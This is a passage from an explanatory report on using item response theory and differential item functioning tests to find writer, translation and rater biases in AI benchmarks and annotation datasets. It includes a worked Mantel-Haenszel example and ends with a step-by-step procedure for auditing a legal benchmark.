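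A minority can be worse off even when a well-weighted average improves. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone. Compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the US sample as a whole better, but non-white participants were worse off. Khalaf and colleagues address this by maximising the win rate in whichever group is served worst. On Arena's data, the usual form of their method selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the version that protects the worst-served language group selected a mix of four models. This version doesn't require deciding how much each group should count, but someone still has to decide which groups to protect.

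## Statistical tests for items and raters that behave differently

Item response theory resembles the statistical model behind HUMAINE, but it scores each AI model against benchmark items instead of against other models. Exam developers use it to find questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group of students, and researchers have adapted it to AI benchmarks and to annotators.

### Ability, difficulty, discrimination and guessing

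In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, every test-taker has an ability θ and every item has a difficulty *b*:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

The two-parameter model multiplies θ − *b* by the item's discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the item separates weak test-takers from strong ones. The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate, *c*, for test-takers who get the item right without the ability it tests:

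chance of a correct answer = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The table shows how likely an AI model is to answer an item correctly when its ability is one unit below, equal to, or one unit above the item's difficulty.

| Item | One below | Equal | One above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter model | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| High discrimination (*a* = 2) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Low discrimination (*a* = 0.2) | 45% | 50% | 55% |
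| Guessing rate of 25% (*a* = 1) | 45% | 63% | 80% |

Low discrimination in an item can be a sign of a wrong answer key, because strong models that give the true answer are marked wrong. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 models, and found that many of the items with low discrimination were mislabelled.

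All three versions assume that a more able model has a better chance on every item. Models P and Q, whose ranking reversed between questions from two pools of writers, would violate this assumption. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) check for such violations one item at a time.

### A worked test

Suppose writer A's version of the drinking-age question asks about the United States, and writer B's version names no country. A researcher gives each version to a random half of 200 models. Giving every model both versions would allow a more precise paired test, but exam developers usually have to compare separate groups. The researcher divides the models into a weaker and a stronger stratum by their scores on the rest of the benchmark.

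| Stratum | Version A: right, wrong | Version B: right, wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 20, 30 | 10, 40 | 2.67 |
| Stronger models | 45, 5 | 40, 10 | 2.25 |

The odds of a correct answer are the number right divided by the number wrong, and the odds ratio divides version A's odds by version B's. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the strata into one ratio, with 100 as the number of models in each:

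(20 × 40 / 100 + 45 × 10 / 100) / (10 × 30 / 100 + 40 × 5 / 100) = 12.5 / 5 = 2.5

Among models of similar ability, the odds of a correct answer are therefore 2.5 times as high on version A. The testing industry converts this ratio to the delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by 2.35, which gives 2.15 here (ignoring the sign, which only shows the direction).

*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes the industry's usual DIF classes. DIF is large if it is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. The standard error in this example is about 0.85, so 2.15 is clearly different from zero but not significantly greater than 1. The DIF is therefore only intermediate. With 300 models and the same proportions, it would count as large.

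Dividing the models by ability matters little here because the researcher assigned the versions at random, but it matters much more when the groups already exist. If American models are stronger overall than French ones, they will do better on most items, so the researcher has to compare equally able models to tell whether a particular item favours the American ones.

Version B is harder by a similar ratio in both strata, so using it would lower most models' scores without necessarily changing their order. To find items that distort the ranking, the researcher should instead compare groups of models on the same version. If American models tend to assume that users are American, version B could favour them over equally able models that ask for the user's location.

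Testing hundreds of items also produces false alarms. On a 500-item benchmark with no differential item functioning (DIF), testing each item at the 5% level would still flag about 25 items, so a long list of flagged items does not by itself show a writer effect.

School exams give some idea of how common DIF is when writers try to avoid it. Maeda and Lu studied about 42,000 English and mathematics items from American state tests, with more than 1,300 girls and 1,300 boys per item on average. About 6% of the items favoured one gender by at least 1 on the delta scale or an equivalent measure, and about 1% did so by at least 1.5.

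They also trained a language model to predict DIF from an item's wording. Many of the words it associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the exam was supposed to cover. Deleting those items would have made the exam look fairer while leaving out part of what it was meant to measure.

### DIF in translated benchmarks

DIF seems to be far more common in translated AI benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested just over 100 open models on each of two benchmarks: MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. Compared with the English version, an average of 48.3% of the MGSM items tested and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items showed significant DIF.

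To get these figures, they used anchor items to separate an item's difficulty from the models' general weakness in a language. They assumed the anchors were equally hard in every language once overall ability was taken into account. If the anchors are on average 0.8 units harder in Swahili than in English, and another item is 2.0 units harder, the models' weaker Swahili explains 0.8 units of that item's difference and the remaining 1.2 units are DIF.

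Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages as anchors. On MGSM, this left 187 items to test against 63 anchors. If none of the anchors had differential item functioning (DIF), the share of items with DIF would be about 36% for the whole benchmark, compared with 48.3% for the tested items. The researchers also chose the anchors from the same results they then tested, so some anchors may have looked stable by luck.

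The shifts were large as well as common. They averaged 1.14 units on MGSM, or about 2.7 on the delta scale, although this average ignores the direction of each shift, so random error inflates it. On Global MMLU, much of the DIF came from Swahili, which had a rate of 69%. The rates for the other five translations ranged from 21% to 27% and averaged 24%.

DIF was most common in science and mathematics (45.1%) and least common in the humanities (23.5%), which is surprising because one might expect translation to affect culturally specific questions most. Yet the order of items from easiest to hardest was more stable in scientific subjects than in others. This may be because scientific items differ so much in difficulty that even large shifts seldom change their order.

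These results are a poor guide to how much a change of writer matters. A translator tries to keep the content and answer key, but changing the language also changes how well models understand the question. Two writers working in English use the same language but may choose different topics, assumptions and answer conventions. If they write about entirely different topics, there are no matching items to compare, so a researcher would have to test whether each writer's whole batch favours certain models.

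Dhar and colleagues also found that an item's discrimination hardly carried over between languages. On a scale where 1 means every language ranks the items identically, agreement on MGSM was 0.54 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination. Developers who shorten a benchmark by keeping the items that best separate models may therefore be choosing items that do so only in the original version.

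### Raters with different thresholds

The same approach works for people who rate text. The many-facet Rasch model adds the rater to the equation:

log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring ratings = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold between the two ratings

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) used a faceted Rasch model to score about 50,000 social media comments. Around 11,000 people rated them on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The model estimates each rater's severity, meaning their reluctance to call a comment hateful, so a comment doesn't get a lower score just because it went to reluctant raters. Perspectivists could object that this adjustment treats a group's consistent view as an error to remove.

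The adjustment also assumes that a rater is equally severe about all comments. A rater whose severity depends on whom the comment attacks shows differential rater functioning, the equivalent of DIF for raters. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) tested for this in 4,276 annotators who had rated both comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, by estimating each annotator's severity separately for the two groups of comments.

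The typical Black annotator had 1.42 times the odds of giving a higher hatefulness rating when the target was Black rather than white, after adjusting for the comments' estimated hatefulness. The figure for white annotators was 0.97, but this does not show that they were neutral, because they were the majority and so probably had the most influence on the hatefulness estimates. In a comparison of eight racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators all gave significantly higher ratings to comments about their own group.

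Group averages can hide this pattern. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports average scores of 0.07 for white annotators and 0.03 for non-white annotators in the same collection, a tiny difference given a standard deviation of about 2.3. But those scores already adjust for each annotator's leniency, so they can't show that the two groups were equally lenient.

Annotators also decided whom each comment targeted, and they often disagreed. Some of the apparent differences in severity could therefore come from how comments were sorted into groups.

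Language models used as raters have similar tendencies. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the human raters of this collection. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater. The models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

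They then tested how each model rated comments about 14 groups. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant difference, far more than chance would produce. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scores predicted, while most rated comments about gay people as less hateful.

The test can identify a disagreement between models and annotators but not who is right. The models may be too sensitive about Muslims, or the human scores may be too low. If few of the annotators were Muslim, and people are more sensitive to attacks on their own group, a panel with more Muslims might have agreed with the models.

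Sachdeva and Boudol also give an example of a validity problem that a benchmark maker would miss by checking only agreement. The models agreed fairly well on whether comments called for violence, scoring 0.76 on a measure similar to kappa. But the five possible answers to that question did not work as an ordered scale, in which each step up requires a more violent comment.

### Models that suit particular items

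DIF tests require an analyst to choose the groups in advance. The latent space item response model (LSIRM) can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's overall performance + item's easiness − distance between model and item

The analysis places models and items on a two-dimensional map, with each model near the items it answers better than its overall performance and the items' difficulty would predict.

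Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, mapped 1,348 open models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Items often clustered by their correct answer instead of their content. On the Web of Lies task, one model correctly answered all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and missed all 128 whose answer was "No". Another did the opposite. They scored 49% and 51%, apparently because each gave the same answer to every item.

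The researchers then added a term for how well each model does on items with a given correct answer. A version of Phi-3-mini had answered 3,253 items correctly, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had answered 3,239. When the researchers excluded the new term from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. These shifts were extreme, and the median model moved 61 places out of 1,348.

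A benchmark's makers could use the same method with writers in place of correct answers. The new term would estimate how much each model gains or loses on a particular writer's items, which is the model-by-writer part of a score in generalizability theory. With several writers per country, the makers could also estimate a term for each country.

An adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better, however. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on answer labels, such as A or B, with a ranking based on the full text of the answers. The correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88 when they adjusted for the models' tendencies with particular labels. Benchmark makers should therefore have a reason to think that a writer effect is irrelevant to the construct before they remove it from the scores.

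### One ability or several

An item can also favour certain models because it tests a different ability from the rest. If a legal benchmark includes a few tax calculations, models that are good at arithmetic will do unusually well on those items, whoever wrote them. Analysts who run a DIF test with a single overall score for ability could mistake this for an effect of the writer.

Factor analysis checks whether one underlying ability or several best explain a set of scores. In his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns applied it to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 BBH tasks. The standard method produced one dominant factor accounting for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. This factor was related to model size, so Kearns suspected it mostly reflected size rather than a distinct ability.

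Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities model" that adds the effect of model size on ability and relates ability to scores through an S-shaped curve, as item response theory does, instead of a straight line. In this model, two factors of similar importance replaced the dominant one. They accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation.

The curve seems to have caused the split, since a version with the curve and no term for size produced almost the same result, 41% and 37%. Kearns instead attributes the improvement to separating size from ability. The full model's average error in predicting scores on tasks left out of the analysis was 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

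The thesis is still useful for judging how similar two writers' items are. The average correlation between BBH tasks was 0.64, even though they range from sarcasm to geometry, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns allowed for model size. Large, capable models do better on almost everything, so a correlation of 0.64 between two writers' sets of legal questions would be very weak evidence that both sets measure legal knowledge.

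### What these tests can miss

The most serious limitation is that DIF tests can't detect an assumption that all the items share. If every question in a legal benchmark is written on the assumption that American law applies, no item will stand out, because the anchors have the same fault as the items under test.

Another problem is that AI models are not independent test-takers, since many are variants of the same base model and developers train on overlapping data. Suppose the two groups in the worked example were American and Chinese models instead of random halves, each made up of ten families of ten models. If answers within a family had a correlation of 0.2 after allowing for ability, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The standard error would rise from 0.85 to 1.42, and the difference of 2.15 could easily be due to chance.

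The models that researchers can test are also an unrepresentative sample. Kearns points out that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes quickly. Maeda and Lu say that differential item functioning (DIF) analysis needs at least hundreds of test-takers in each group, but the datasets in the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* cover between 11 and 252 models each.

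Small open models can supply enough test-takers for a DIF analysis, but they may not behave like the models people most want to compare. Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Odd wording may make a small model fail an item that a frontier model would answer correctly, so some of the DIF they found might disappear with stronger models.

Even a reliable DIF result doesn't show which version of an item is better, because that depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. People still have to read the flagged items and decide, for example, whether the drinking-age question should name a country.

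### A procedure for one benchmark

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether its writers' nationality affects a 500-item benchmark of legal knowledge. It could recruit five writers from each of five countries, have each writer contribute 20 items, and then take the following steps.

1. **Record who wrote each item.** Every writer gets a code, which the organisation links to their country, languages, age, gender and legal training. All writers receive the same instructions, sample items and pay. The organisation also keeps first drafts and rejected items, because editors and filters can introduce or remove differences between countries.

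2. **Hold out writers.** Analysts recalculate the ranking without each writer's items, and then without each country's. If two models differ by 30 points on one writer's items and are equal on the rest, removing that writer changes the gap by only 1.2 points. Removing a whole country with the same difference changes it by 6. To tell national differences from personal ones, analysts should also remove random sets of five writers from mixed countries and see whether the ranking changes as much.

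3. **Test for DIF.** Analysts group the models by a trait chosen in advance, such as the developer's country, and allow for models that belong to the same family. They estimate each model's ability from items by other writers, so that a writer's habits don't affect the comparison. Lawyers from several countries then read the flagged items without knowing which models they favour. For a sample of items, a writer from another country also produces a second version, as in the worked example.

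4. **Commission a duplicate set.** New writers from the same countries repeat the work, as in Cronbach's duplicate experiment. A further set from writers in other countries would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of countries.

5. **Check against an outside criterion.** The analysts need evidence that doesn't depend on these writers. Hofmann and colleagues tested how well results on one benchmark predicted models' ranks on another for the same ability. This is a cheap check, but the other benchmark's writers may have made the same assumptions. A better criterion would be how lawyers in several countries rate the models' answers to real clients' questions. If the duplicate sets produce different rankings, the one that better predicts these ratings is the better guide for that use.

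The choice of clients in the last step depends on whom the benchmark is for. If it is meant only for American users, the questions should come from American clients.

Outsiders can repeat this analysis only if the organisation publishes more than overall scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for releasing the content of each item, the test conditions, the models' responses and the score for each response. Its proposed format keeps the original item separate from the prompt the model received, which helps analysts distinguish the writer's wording from changes made during testing.

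A study of writer effects also needs the writers' codes and backgrounds, the identity of anyone who edited an item, and the model family of each test-taker. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish annotators' demographics, pay, recruitment materials, selection, training and quality checks, and the same list would suit question writers.

Publishing all this could identify individual writers, especially if only one person has a given combination of country, age and training. Broader categories reduce that risk, and researchers could get the details under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing the questions also lets developers train models on them. But a table of right and wrong answers, with codes for items, writers and models, is enough to hold out particular writers' questions and run most DIF tests, so even the makers of a private benchmark could release one. Outsiders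 would still need to read the flagged items to find out why those items favour some models.
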